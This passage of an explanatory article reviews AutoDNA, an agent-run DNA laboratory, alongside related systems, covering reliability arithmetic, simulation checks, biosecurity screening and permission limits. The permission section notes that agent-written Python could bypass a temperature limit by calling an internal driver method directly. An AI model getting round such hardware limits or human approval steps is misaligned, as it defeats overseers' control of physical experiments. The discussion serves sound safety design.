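So the result rules out a badly unreliable robot, but the robot could still be too unreliable for a diagnostic laboratory. Checking only whether positives and negatives agree can also miss pipetting errors. If the positive samples glow far above the user's threshold of 3000, the pipette could dispense inaccurate volumes without changing any classification.

The preprint doesn't give enough support for its claim about the fluorescence values. To show that two methods are equivalent, a statistician first decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the real difference is smaller than that. Finding no difference among eight samples is much weaker evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss one. Wu and colleagues don't name the test they used or say how large a difference would matter.

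According to 网易科技, the manual controls in the 2026 paper followed the same steps as the robot. They are therefore a sensible check on the robot's volumes, temperatures and timing, but they reveal little about the procedure itself, because a poor choice of incubation time would affect both sets of results equally. The test also required almost no scientific judgment at the end, since the user had supplied the threshold. Turner notes that people interpreted some of the results in other parts of the paper.

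### Coscientist, an early case

The idea of giving a language model an instrument's documentation predates AutoDNA. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built around OpenAI's GPT-4. Its planning model could search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and send an experiment to an Opentrons OT-2, a liquid-handling robot with a well-documented Python interface.

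The documentation search matched text by meaning rather than exact words. Software converted each section of the Opentrons documentation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. It converted GPT-4's question in the same way and returned the sections with the closest lists. GPT-4 could then look up the commands it needed without being given the whole manual.

One experiment tested this with a heater-shaker that Opentrons released after GPT-4's training data ended. The team asked Coscientist to use it for two reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Coscientist worked out the volumes and wrote a program, but used the wrong name for one of the heater-shaker's functions. It looked up the documentation and corrected the name, and the second version ran, though people still moved the plates between instruments. Chemical analysis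 found the expected product of each reaction.

Coscientist comes close to a condition missing from AutoDNA's comparison, in which the agent has the manufacturer's documentation but no atomic services. It shows that a 2023 model could control at least one robot this way. But the Opentrons interface is already a convenient set of Python functions, so the manufacturer had done much of the work that AutoDNA's code agent does itself. Atomic services should help most with instruments whose manuals describe buttons and menus, and with programs that combine machines from several manufacturers. Wu and colleagues do not test either case separately.

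In another trial, Coscientist wrote a command for Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers, in a specialized language that GPT-4 did not know. After reading the documentation, Coscientist chose the right function, and the laboratory ran the command on a caffeine sample. The results showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the liquid, so the measurement was flawed even though the code was valid. Counting the programs that run will therefore overstate the number of good experiments.

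### ProtoPilot and BioLab Bench

In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) present ProtoPilot, an agent system, and BioLab Bench, a benchmark for measuring how well it converts written procedures into instrument commands. The benchmark has 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology, which the team derived from 98 reference protocols and sorted into three levels of difficulty.

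ProtoPilot converts a request in more stages than AutoDNA. It writes a general protocol, expands it into a detailed procedure, adapts the procedure to a particular device and then writes code. Its coding agent has a library of "skills", reusable instructions for making vague quantities exact, laying out labware and calling the device's functions. The system revises these skills when a check or an experiment fails. Unlike atomic services, many skills describe how an experienced operator would use an instrument.

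The pass rates refer to a software check that the team calls a gate. To pass, a program has to meet three requirements:

1. It is valid Python.
2. Its values match those in the written procedure for the device.
3. The device maker's software accepts it, which requires that no two items occupy the same position, that every volume is within the pipette's range, and that the labware is compatible.

The pass rate is the share of tasks whose programs met all three criteria. No liquid moves during the check. The main results below include LabScript-AI, another specialized system for writing laboratory robot code, and OpenTrons-AI, which is built only for Opentrons robots.

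| Robot | Tasks | ProtoPilot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGI AlphaTool | 294 | 96.6% | LabScript-AI 64.6%; best general-purpose model 35.0% |
| Opentrons OT-2 | 34 | 88.2% | OpenTrons-AI 32.4%; LabScript-AI 32.4% |
| Tecan EVO | 34 | 91.2% | LabScript-AI 8.8% |

The Opentrons figures come from a separate set of 34 tasks, not the full 294. ProtoPilot passed 30 of the 34 and OpenTrons-AI passed 11. With so few tasks, the true pass rates are uncertain, roughly 73% to 95% for ProtoPilot and 19% to 49% for OpenTrons-AI, but these ranges do not overlap and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

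General-purpose models can write code that looks right but fails. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.9% for fidelity to the protocol, yet only 7.5% of its programs passed. A likely reason is that one wrong command is enough to fail a program. If each command had an independent 98% chance of being right, a program of 100 commands would be entirely right only 13% of the time (0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.13). The model's scores date from mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

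Success also fell sharply as tasks became harder. The best general-purpose model passed 80% of the easiest tasks, but none reached 41% at the middle level or 21% at the hardest. AutoDNA's RPA test, with three additions and one temperature, would probably fall near the easy end, so one successful program there is a poor guide to how often the code agent would succeed at a task such as preparing DNA for sequencing. AutoDNA did complete such longer procedures, which is evidence in its favour, but a completed run does not show how many programs failed before it.

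The benchmark may be biased, because the team that built ProtoPilot also built the tasks and the gate. Some team members also work at Genoria AI, which MGI (2026), the maker of the AlphaTool, describes as its subsidiary, so the team had an advantage on that robot. The results on other makers' machines are therefore more persuasive, although they come from the same team and a similar gate.

The pass rates also can't be compared directly with AutoDNA's result. BioLab Bench mostly concerns programs for one liquid-handling workstation at a time, whereas AutoDNA's program has to coordinate separate machines and an arm that carries tubes between them. But AutoDNA's code agent calls functions defined by its own team's system, while ProtoPilot had to produce code that worked with software from four manufacturers. Comparing the two interfaces would require giving the same model the same tasks on the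 same instruments, once through atomic services and once through the manufacturers' own functions.

Jiang and colleagues also ran some of ProtoPilot's programs on real equipment in separate experiments. The system produced 15 of 16 planned mutations in two genes for light-producing enzymes; the other failed when the DNA did not copy properly. In a longer experiment that assembled DNA from short pieces, bacteria grew even on the control plate, where none should have grown. ProtoPilot diagnosed a weakened antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. It rewrote the procedure with fresh plates and a smaller volume, and the second attempt worked. The gate could not have caught the problem in the failed first attempt, because a program can have correct syntax, volumes and labware and still use a plate whose antibiotic has lost its strength.

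## Checking commands before they run

Before a laboratory runs a program, it needs to know whether the code is valid, whether the physical sequence will work, and whether anyone should do the experiment at all. ProtoPilot's gate covers only part of this. A program can pass one of these checks and fail another. The call `thermal_cycler.start(5)` is valid code even when the block is empty, and a program for a dangerous experiment can have no errors in its code or its chemistry. The AutoDNA team has described checks on the code and on the physical sequence. Chen has named safeguards that the laboratory would need for deciding whether an experiment should go ahead, but neither the 2025 preprint nor the reports of the 2026 paper describe any in use.

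### AutoDNA's two reported catches

Conventional software can check whether code is valid. Python rejects a line with a missing bracket, and a service with a built-in limit can reject a temperature of 390 °C. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* describes a check of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed protein-making experiments for the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and software compared each design with a schema, a formal list of the required entries and the form each must take.

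A check of a program's form can easily miss an omitted step, because the remaining commands may all be correct. In the preprint's nucleic acid test, for example, the program left out a reagent transfer, and AutoDNA's code agent used the instrument descriptions to correct the error. Without the correction, the thermal cycler and the fluorometer would have run on empty wells. The fluorometer would probably have returned a low number for each well, and AutoDNA, which was instructed to count readings above 3000 as positive, could have reported negative samples instead of an error.

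Wu and colleagues credit this correction to the code agent and do not mention a simulation. According to 网易科技's summary of James Zou's commentary, the 2026 system first runs the generated code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and the positions of labware (tubes, plates, racks and tips). In one experiment, the simulation caught code that would have taken a fluorescence reading before the sample container was in the instrument. 江 lists program checking among the jobs of the execution and scheduling system, which suggests that the check no longer depends only on the agent that wrote the code.

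A simulation applies the same rule at every call, but a language model rereading its own program may miss the same gap twice. This difference matters more in longer programs.

The public evidence for each of AutoDNA's checks is a single example. Neither the preprint nor the press coverage reports how many errors the checks caught, how many they missed, or how often they stopped a program that would have worked.

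### A worked example of state tracking

A simulation like this keeps a record of the laboratory's state, including each tube's location and liquid volume. At every call, it checks the call's preconditions against the record. If they hold, it updates the record with the call's effects and goes on to the next call.

This illustrative example does not come from AutoDNA, but it uses the volumes from the 2026 virus test. Eight reaction tubes each contain 47 microlitres of buffer and sample, and the pipette has to add 3 microlitres of activator to each. The activator tube contains 25 microlitres, but the pipette tip cannot reach the last 3 microlitres.

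| Call | Activator before (µL) | Activator after (µL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer 3 µL to tube 1 | 25 | 22 | Continue |
| Transfer 3 µL to each of tubes 2 to 7 | 22 | 4 | Continue |
| Transfer 3 µL to tube 8 | 4 | 1 | Stop: at least 3 µL must remain |

The eight transfers need 24 microlitres in total, so a check that only compared this total with the 25 in the tube would have let the program run. The precondition for transfer number *k* is stricter:

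$$25 - 3k \ge 3, \quad\text{so}\quad k \le \tfrac{22}{3} \approx 7.3.$$

There is only enough activator for seven full transfers. On a real bench, the eighth tip would have drawn up some air, tube 8 would have received too little activator, and a positive sample there might have looked negative. In the simulation, the program stops at a known call, and the agent can ask for at least 27 microlitres of activator before anything moves.

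Positions work the same way. A call to `robot.move_tube` changes the recorded location of the reaction tubes from the thermal cycler to the fluorometer, and `fluorometer.start` requires them to be there. If the code agent writes these two calls in the wrong order, the precondition for the reading fails. The 2026 simulation caught essentially this error.

The record also has to be correct when the simulation starts. If yesterday's experiment used 10 microlitres of the activator and the simulation still begins from 25, it will approve transfers that need more activator than is left. One remedy is a digital twin, a software copy of a real system that keeps receiving data from it. Zou recommends digital twins of laboratories so that agents can test and improve their plans before a costly real run.

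Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe VERID, a digital twin they built at Google, in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*. Before each block of commands, VERID copies the twin's current state and runs the block on the copy. Only blocks that pass reach the hardware. 网易科技 does not specify whether AutoDNA's simulation also starts from live data, though AutoDNA's hardware agent monitors the instruments' status.

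VERID also tracks pipette tips, elapsed time and the shapes of containers. In one trial, the agent tried to lower eight pipette channels into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres but the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move, and the agent changed its plan to use seven channels. A simulator that tracked only volumes and positions would have missed the collision. *UniLabOS* can also simulate a robot's movements to check for collisions before it sends a command. The reports on AutoDNA mention the positions of labware, but not the paths the robotic arms take between them.

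### What a simulation cannot detect

A program can be physically possible and still ruin the experiment. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pipette tip that touches a sample containing DNA and then a control that should contain none. The robot maker's simulator accepts the program and every volume adds up, but DNA left on the tip can turn the control positive. In AutoDNA's virus test, a reused tip could make a healthy pig's sample test positive.

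To catch such errors, Setty and colleagues gave language models 22 written rules about particular kinds of experiment, then tested them on 24 programs for an Opentrons robot. Thirteen contained a planted error. The other 11 were supposed to be correct, but two, both from Opentrons' tutorials, also reused tips. All five models caught every planted error, with or without the rules. The rules mainly prevented false alarms. Each model wrongly flagged one to three of the nine correct programs when given the rules, whereas GPT-4o flagged eight without them. Because each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, the test doesn't show how the checker would handle a mistake that no rule covers.

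A simulation also assumes that every instrument does what the command asks. If a tip clogs, the simulation still records a transfer of 3 microlitres, and only a sensor can detect that the liquid did not move. Setty and colleagues note that costly pipetting robots from Hamilton and Tecan monitor the pressure in each channel. The cheaper Opentrons OT-2 does not, so they pointed a camera at its pipette. The camera system detected a missing tip in all five trials. It detected incomplete dispensing in three of five trials with each of two coloured dyes, but in none of five with water. When they sent every image to a larger vision model, it detected all the dye failures but only one of the five with water. Many molecular biology reagents are as clear as water, so such a camera would be of limited use to AutoDNA. Wu and colleagues do not mention cameras or pressure sensors.

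In the AutoDNA preprint's DNA synthesis, the most common error by far was a missing base, at 2.35%, against 0.25% for an extra base and 0.12% for a wrong one. The average yield was 97.7% per added base, which leaves about 83% of strands complete after eight additions. Wu and colleagues suspect that clumped magnetic beads are the main cause of the missing bases, presumably because reagents do not easily reach DNA inside a clump. A simulation of the same program would not have revealed any clumping, because it would have shown only that the right volumes were in the right tubes.

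A tube's recorded volume doesn't show whether the enzyme in it still works, either. The weakened antibiotic in ProtoPilot's experiment was this kind of fault. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) also lists contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that make what happens on the bench differ from the plan. If a technician swaps two samples while loading them, the record is wrong from the first call, but every later check still passes.

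An error in a service's description may be even harder to find, because the code agent and the simulation may share it. For example, the agent might misread a manual and describe the duration in `start` as minutes when the machine uses seconds. If it then writes `start(5)`, a simulation built from the same description would record a five-minute incubation, but the real incubation would last five seconds. This risk is hypothetical for AutoDNA, since the public accounts do not explain how the team built the simulation. An engineer could rule out this mistake by timing one call on the real machine.

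An agent may not recognize a physical fault even after the fault has spoiled the data. Delley and colleagues asked their agent to dilute four dyes by half in each of 11 steps. For three of the dyes, the concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step instead of 2. At a factor of 1.45, 11 steps dilute a dye about 60 times instead of 2,048 times. The agent suspected poor mixing but did not find its cause. A person who watched the video saw that the pipette was at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and some tips pressed against the floor and became partly blocked. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

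Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, which introduces a specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices, reports a similar experience at the biotechnology company Genentech. Protein samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to guide the agent, Claude, to recognize that the problem was physical and not a software bug.

### Whether the experiment should go ahead

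Turner quotes a warning from Zou's commentary: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Someone could still use a laboratory to cause harm even if its equipment and procedures work without accidents. Zou's main recommendation is to screen proposed experiments before the laboratory conducts them, especially as more people gain access to autonomous laboratories.

The simulation check cannot do this screening, because volumes, positions and settings do not reveal an experiment's purpose. The atomic services do not reveal it either, since a harmless experiment and a harmful one may both consist of transfers, mixing and heating. A filter that examined one call at a time would therefore have little information about the experiment's purpose. A screener needs to know the whole procedure's purpose, which biological material it involves and who requested it.

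Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, raised a related objection in Heidi Ledford's news report on the paper for *Nature*. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," he said, adding that a person can't keep track of it. Chen replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps at which a human authorizes the work and a way to monitor and pause running experiments.

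Chen's reply largely accepts the objection, but how often a person should have to approve the agent's actions remains an open question. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a strict system with three levels of privilege. In safe mode, the agent can only read data. In what the paper calls unsafe mode, it can also edit and run code, but the experimenter must approve each such operation. AutoDNA could not ask for approval of every call. At ten seconds each, approving the 11,382 operations of the 2026 storage run would take a person about 32 hours, and anyone who had approved several thousand pipette movements would probably have stopped reading them. Approving the whole plan takes less time and gives the reviewer more to judge, but it does not address Lucks's point about losing track of the work afterwards. Addressing that point requires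 someone to watch the run and be able to stop it.

The published demonstrations give little cause for immediate alarm. Turner points out that they covered only nucleic acid experiments, with no cells or animals, and that the paper does not show that novices could do dangerous work with the system. The DNA strands in the preprint were eight bases long. At a yield of 97.7% per base, only about one in a thousand strands would reach 300 bases, the length of a very short gene. Turner wants evaluations of what people can do with the complete system, including whether its screening catches prohibited experiments before they run.

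### Where permission limits could sit

If every instrument receives its commands through one interface, that interface is a natural place to enforce limits. An experiment's purpose is hard to judge there, so screening has to happen earlier, when a user submits a request or when the planner agent has finished the procedure. Turner would also control who has access and record who authorized the work.

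After a person has approved a plan, software can check that the agent follows it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The researcher gives a single approval covering the goal, the method, the permitted samples and the maximum number of injections, and separately switches on the agent's access. The agent can then propose measurements, but separate services check each request against the approved limits and a list of permitted methods. The researcher can stop everything at any time. In one experiment, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 samples. The log contains 12 automatic refusals, including one from before the researcher had switched on access.

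The experiment also showed that an approved limit could be changed without going through the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went directly into the stored record. It did no harm here because the researcher wanted it, but a limit offers little protection if people or software can edit it without approval.

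The agent must not be able to bypass the limits either. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) argues that written instructions cannot enforce limits, because a model may misapply them, and that the system should block out-of-range requests before they reach the hardware. This is harder in AutoDNA because its code agent writes Python, which lets programs access an object's internal parts. In the earlier thermal cycler example, a program could skip the temperature limit by calling `thermal_cycler.driver.write_target(200)` directly.

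A safer design runs the services as a separate program that accepts only named commands. In *PUDA* (2026), another interface between agents and laboratory hardware, an agent can choose a command and supply its values but cannot rewrite the device code during an experiment. For riskier actions, such as heating a reactor, the agent can wait for a person's approval.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter for ion-trapping equipment that checks every call from the agent, enforces numerical bounds for each device, and requires human approval for sensitive operations. The system's automatic review can guarantee safety only for programs whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements. AutoDNA's simulation would have the same problem with a program that added more reagent whenever fluorescence exceeded 3000. The simulated fluorometer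 has no real reading to return, so the check would have to try both outcomes. The virus test avoids this problem because its sequence of calls is fixed.

In Anthropic's specification, each device has a reference file that lists the safety limits the driver will enforce. These limits can stop a heater from overheating, but they do not screen experiments. Anthropic is still developing its protections against misuse.

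The public accounts of AutoDNA do not describe permission limits at any of these points. In the preprint, the reagent agent rejects procedures that need chemicals the laboratory lacks, but this check covers only stock, not whether the user is allowed to do the experiment. It gives the people who restock the reagents some practical control. During the 2026 storage run, however, they refilled reagents when the system reminded them to, and a person who responds to a reminder may not know what the next experiment is for.

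## Moving samples between machines over thousands of operations

AutoDNA treats the arms and pipettes that carry samples like any other instrument, with their own atomic services. To move a tube from the thermal cycler to the fluorometer, the code agent adds one call, `robot.move_tube`. The preprint's sample program for the nucleic acid test contains that call three times: to put the tubes in the thermal cycler, to take them to the fluorometer and to bring them back.

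The arm moves a sample in its container, but the pipette can also move the liquid alone by drawing it out and dispensing it into another container. Pipetting is the only option when two instruments take different kinds of tube, but it uses up a tip and leaves a little liquid behind. Wu and colleagues report that, with both methods, reagents can pass between any two instruments on the platform.

If each of the 25 instruments has one known loading position, the arm needs only those positions and safe paths between them, so nobody has to program a separate motion for every pair of instruments.

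### What one move requires

The arm can carry out this one-line call only if the tube is where the software has recorded it and the gripper fits the tube and can hold it firmly without popping the lid. The destination needs an empty hole of the right size, and a thermal cycler's cover has to be open. The tube's lid should be closed during the move and open again when the pipette arrives. AutoDNA's published examples include a service for closing lids but none for opening them. It probably has one, since the pipette in the DNA storage experiment has to get back into the tubes after thermal cycling.

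Wu and colleagues describe the positioning as accurate on the scale of micrometres and the volumes as precise on the scale of microlitres, and 江 gives the same two scales for the 2026 version. These are only orders of magnitude, so a positioning error of 5 micrometres or 50 would fit the description. The volumes leave less room for error. The 3 microlitres of activator in the virus test make a drop less than 2 millimetres across, and an error of one microlitre would change the dose by a third.

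An error of 50 micrometres is small enough for picking up a tube. A bigger danger is that the rack has moved. If a technician puts a rack back two millimetres out of place, an arm that returns to exactly the same point every time will miss every tube in it. Technicians did restock this laboratory during its longest experiment. Some laboratories fix their racks to the bench with pins, and others use a camera to find them. Wu and colleagues do not describe AutoDNA's method.

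### Storing a sentence in DNA

That longest experiment stored a sentence in DNA and read it back. The user supplied "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change", which the team attributes to Stephen Hawking. It takes 46 bytes at one byte per character. The planner agent designed a code to spread the sentence over 78 strands of eight bases each. In every strand, four bases give the strand's place in the sentence, three carry data and one helps correct errors.

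Synthesis therefore required 78 × 8 = 624 base additions. Each addition takes two reactions. An enzyme attaches a chemically blocked base, and another reagent then removes the block so that the next base can attach. The growing strands sit on magnetic beads, and the tubes go to a magnetic rack for washing. If a tube goes to the rack and back after each reaction, it makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 trips before its strand is complete. If each strand has its own tube, an arm carrying one tube at a time would make 78 × 32 = 2,496 trips, so the arm presumably moves tubes in groups.

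The finished DNA stays in a refrigerator until the user asks for the sentence. Reading the DNA takes five more stages. Synthesis and all five of these stages use pipettes and robotic arms.

| Stage | What happens | Other instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | An enzyme builds the strands base by base | Heater-shaker, magnetic rack |
| Storage | The DNA waits in the cold | Refrigerator |
| End-tailing | An enzyme adds extra bases to the ends of the strands | Heater |
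| Amplification | An enzyme copies the strands | Thermal cycler |
| Purification | Beads hold the DNA while a pipette removes the leftover reagents | Magnetic rack, fluorometer |
| Library preparation | The DNA gets the end pieces that the sequencer requires | Heater, thermal cycler, magnetic rack, fluorometer |
| Sequencing | The sequencer reads the bases | Centrifuge, sequencer |

A broken heater would delay two of these stages, but the thermal cycler could take over its work. A broken arm would stop nearly everything, unless another arm could reach the same positions. The stages also depend on one another. The error-correcting base is part of the strand itself, so it could not replace a strand that the arm had dropped.

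In the preprint, AutoDNA read all 78 strands and recovered the sentence. Reports of the 2026 paper seem to describe a second run of the same task, since the quotation and number of strands are the same but the counts are higher.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 paper, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware operations | 9,365 | 11,382 |
| Duration | 162.9 hours (6.8 days) | About 203.5 hours (8.5 days) |
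| Average time per operation | 63 seconds | 64 seconds |
| DNA strands | 78 | 78 |
| Equipment | 25 instruments in the run | More than 20 types on the platform |

The later run took 22% more operations and 25% more time. Its pace was almost the same, so the additional operations account for about 35 of the 41 extra hours. None of the reports explains the increase. The longer duration suggests that the machines did more physical work the second time, perhaps extra washing, since merely dividing services into smaller ones would have raised the operation count but left the duration about the same.

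### How reliable each operation has to be

Suppose every operation has the same chance *p* of failing, failures are independent, and nobody can repair one. The run then finishes only if all 11,382 operations succeed. For an even chance of that,

$$(1-p)^{11{,}382} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 2}{11{,}382} \approx \frac{1}{16{,}400}.$$

To complete even half the runs without a failure, the equipment would have to average 16,400 operations between failures. At one operation every 64 seconds, that is about 12 days of continuous work. For the preprint's shorter run, the required average is about 13,500 operations between failures.

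| Failure rate | Expected failures in 11,382 operations | Chance of finishing without any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.4 | About 1 in 88,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 1 in 16,400 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 89% |

An arm that succeeds 99.9% of the time sounds dependable, but under these assumptions it would almost never get through the storage run.

Real runs are more likely to finish because software or a person can often correct a failure. If each attempt has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of failing but the machine can repeat a failed operation once, both attempts fail only once in a million operations, and the chance of finishing the run rises from 1 in 88,000 to about 99%.

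This works only if the system notices the failure and the failed attempt did no damage. An arm that closes its gripper on empty air can simply try again. A pipette that has dispensed half its liquid can't, because a full second transfer would leave one and a half doses in the tube. If a fraction *f* of failures is beyond repair, the chance of finishing a run of *N* operations is roughly

$$e^{-fpN}.$$

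If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and one failure in ten is unrecoverable, the chance is 32%. Making failures recoverable may therefore help more than making them somewhat rarer. The simulation check does little to achieve either, because it tests only the program.

It is also a poor assumption that failures are independent. A bent gripper or a shifted rack makes the same move fail repeatedly, so a retry is less likely to succeed than calculated. But if failures cluster, the same number of them affects fewer runs, and more runs have none.

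Turner does not say how many equipment failures AutoDNA's "few" were, or in which experiments they occurred. If there were three, all during the storage run of 11,382 operations, the rate was about one in 3,800. At that rate, a run of the same length would have only a 5% chance of finishing without help. A single run isn't enough to establish the failure rate, because even 11,382 operations without a failure would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 1 in 3,800. The team would have to repeat the run several times, and publish the runs that stopped early, before anyone could say how dependable the laboratory is.

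### What people did during the run

Wu and colleagues write in the preprint that reagent replenishment was the only manual work in the storage run. In the 2026 run, people also cleared away waste and restocked other supplies, which VnExpress reports included buffer solutions, tubes and 108 pipette tips. The later run may have needed more help, but more likely the later paper gives a fuller account, since a laboratory that works for a week fills its waste bins.

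The figure of 108 tips is puzzling because it means about one new tip for every six base additions, although each addition involves several liquids. The team may have loaded most of the tips beforehand, or the machines may have reused tips for washing. The figure may also be a count of boxes. Tips commonly come in boxes of 96, so 108 boxes would hold 10,368 tips, not far from one per operation.

These chores and the equipment failures affect AutoDNA's autonomy differently. Software that tracks volumes can predict when a buffer will run out, so a technician can come at a convenient hour, and larger bottles would make the visits less frequent. Jams can't be scheduled, so someone who understands the machine has to be close enough to deal with them.

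Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* distinguishes autonomy from automation by the instructions a scientist gives. With an autonomous laboratory, the scientist asks how an enzyme behaves under certain conditions, without specifying which tip should go to which well. Ginkgo, which builds automated laboratories, sorts them into six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. By Ginkgo's distinction, AutoDNA's storage run was autonomous, because the user asked for a sentence to be stored and the agents worked out the operations.

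The definition is reasonable, and it also suits the company, whose customers still have to load reagents. A laboratory manager would probably want to know how long staff can leave the equipment unattended. The storage run lasted 8.5 days, but the press reports do not give the longest period in which nobody touched the equipment. If people came in every few hours, the run would have saved them a lot of pipetting but still required staff over the weekend.

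### What a count of operations measures

Each call to an atomic service counts as one operation, so the total depends on how much each service does. Copying DNA in the thermal cycler could count as 180 operations or as one. Moving eight tubes in one call counts the same as moving one tube. So two laboratories could do identical chemistry and report totals that differ severalfold.

The preprint's 9,365 operations, including all the reading stages, come to only 15 for each base addition. Most of the writing must therefore consist of a short list of calls, repeated with different bases. The agents had worked out that procedure in an earlier experiment, so the high count does not mean that they made many decisions, either. The nucleic acid test has far fewer operations but may have required about as much new programming.

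The count also doesn't measure how well the chemistry worked. In a separate synthesis experiment, the 2026 system reached an average yield of 97.8% per added base, according to 网易科技, barely above the preprint's figure. At that yield, roughly one eight-base strand in six has an error even if every machine works correctly. The storage run could tolerate this because each tube contains many copies of its strand, and the sequencer reads more than one.

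The number of operations is a fair measure of endurance, as long as the interface stays the same. Thousands of operations can expose problems that a ten-minute demonstration does not. Small errors in position can build up, the software's record of the bench can stop matching the actual bench, and supplies run out at inconvenient times.

### Automation carts at Ginkgo Bioworks

Ginkgo's own laboratory in Boston transports samples more uniformly. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a system of carts, each with one type of instrument and a six-axis robotic arm. Each arm only has to move samples between its own instrument and a track, which carries them from cart to cart. All the samples travel in plates with the same standard outer dimensions, so the grippers only have to fit one shape.

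A plate also carries far more samples per trip than a few tubes. Each plate in these experiments had 384 wells and held 78 different mixtures, four copies of each, along with controls. AutoDNA's tubes have an advantage when samples need different treatment, because an arm can take one tube to the heater and leave the others behind, whereas a plate's wells all have to move together.

GPT-5 used the carts to look for a cheaper way to make a protein with cell extract instead of living cells. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published result.

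GPT-5 only listed the reagents for each well, and software converted the list into a run using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the model could work on the biology instead of debugging instrument programs. AutoDNA's code agent writes the instructions for moving plates itself, so it can send samples through a new sequence of machines without waiting for a person to write a protocol. However, it can also make mistakes in those instructions, a risk GPT-5 avoided because it didn't write them.

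Of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six main rounds, Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two, or 0.4%. In one, the model left out part of a required buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells held more than the intended 20 microlitres. This is probably the incident in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, in which GPT-5 specified a negative volume of water and Ginkgo's technicians ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only two sugars in each well, and no protein formed.

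The 0.4% counts faulty designs rather than breakdowns, so it can't be compared with the failure rates in AutoDNA's storage run. A failure could also do more damage in the storage run. Its steps depended on one another, so an unrepaired failure late in the run could have wasted a week. Ginkgo's plates do not depend on one another within a round, so a laboratory that lost five of 480 would still have 475 sets of results.

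Ginkgo's machines had trouble handling the liquids. In the first round, GPT-5 recorded that supposedly identical wells produced very different amounts of protein, with variation above 40% in some cases. Ginkgo's staff tested the reagents by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and altered others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%. AutoDNA probably faces similar difficulties, because enzymes for DNA work usually come in glycerol, which is syrupy and clings to pipette tips. A transfer service that takes only a source, a destination and a volume can't account for these properties unless the driver adjusts the pipette's speed for each liquid.

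People also prepared the reagents for the carts, loaded them and removed the used plates. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of reagent handling and protocol improvements as one of the work's limitations. The two laboratories are much alike in this respect, despite their different hardware.

### Jams, spills and empty containers

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container stops work at Berkeley's A-Lab, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a chat message, sometimes in the middle of the night, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. A-Lab also had trouble with machines that weren't designed for robots. Early on, the team attached a fake finger to one so the robots could start it.

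A pause of several hours would often do more harm in AutoDNA than in A-Lab, where the powders can usually wait until morning. In AutoDNA, enzymes keep working while a tube sits in a stationary gripper, so the sample incubates longer than the program specified. The person who clears the jam needs to know how long each tube waited to decide whether to continue or start that stage again.

Some laboratories have not automated transport at all. 上海科技's *AI4S走进真实实验室，上海打通自主实验关键一环* (2026) describes another project in Shanghai, in which an AI agent set the parameters for an instrument that measured preservatives and sweeteners in a drink. Connecting the agent to the instrument took two weeks. Staff still do most of the weighing, mixing and filtering, and carry the samples between machines. Zhou Mo (周沫), who leads software development at the company that connected the instruments, said robotic arms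 might take over some of this work, but a success rate of 70% or 80% would not be good enough.

AutoDNA's short virus test requires ten trips between incubation and measurement. At an 80% success rate per trip and without human help, the arm would complete all ten trips in about 11% of tests (0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11). To complete them in 19 out of 20 tests, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per trip.

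## Sharing instruments and substituting one for another

AutoDNA can run several experiments at once, so their programs may need the same arms, pipettes and heaters at the same time. The code agent writes each program as if no other program were using the instruments, and the hardware agent then fits the programs onto the real machines. In the 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with one user's similar DNA synthesis procedures, which the hardware agent merged, and with three users' requests that conflicted over a heater.

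### Programs written for an empty laboratory

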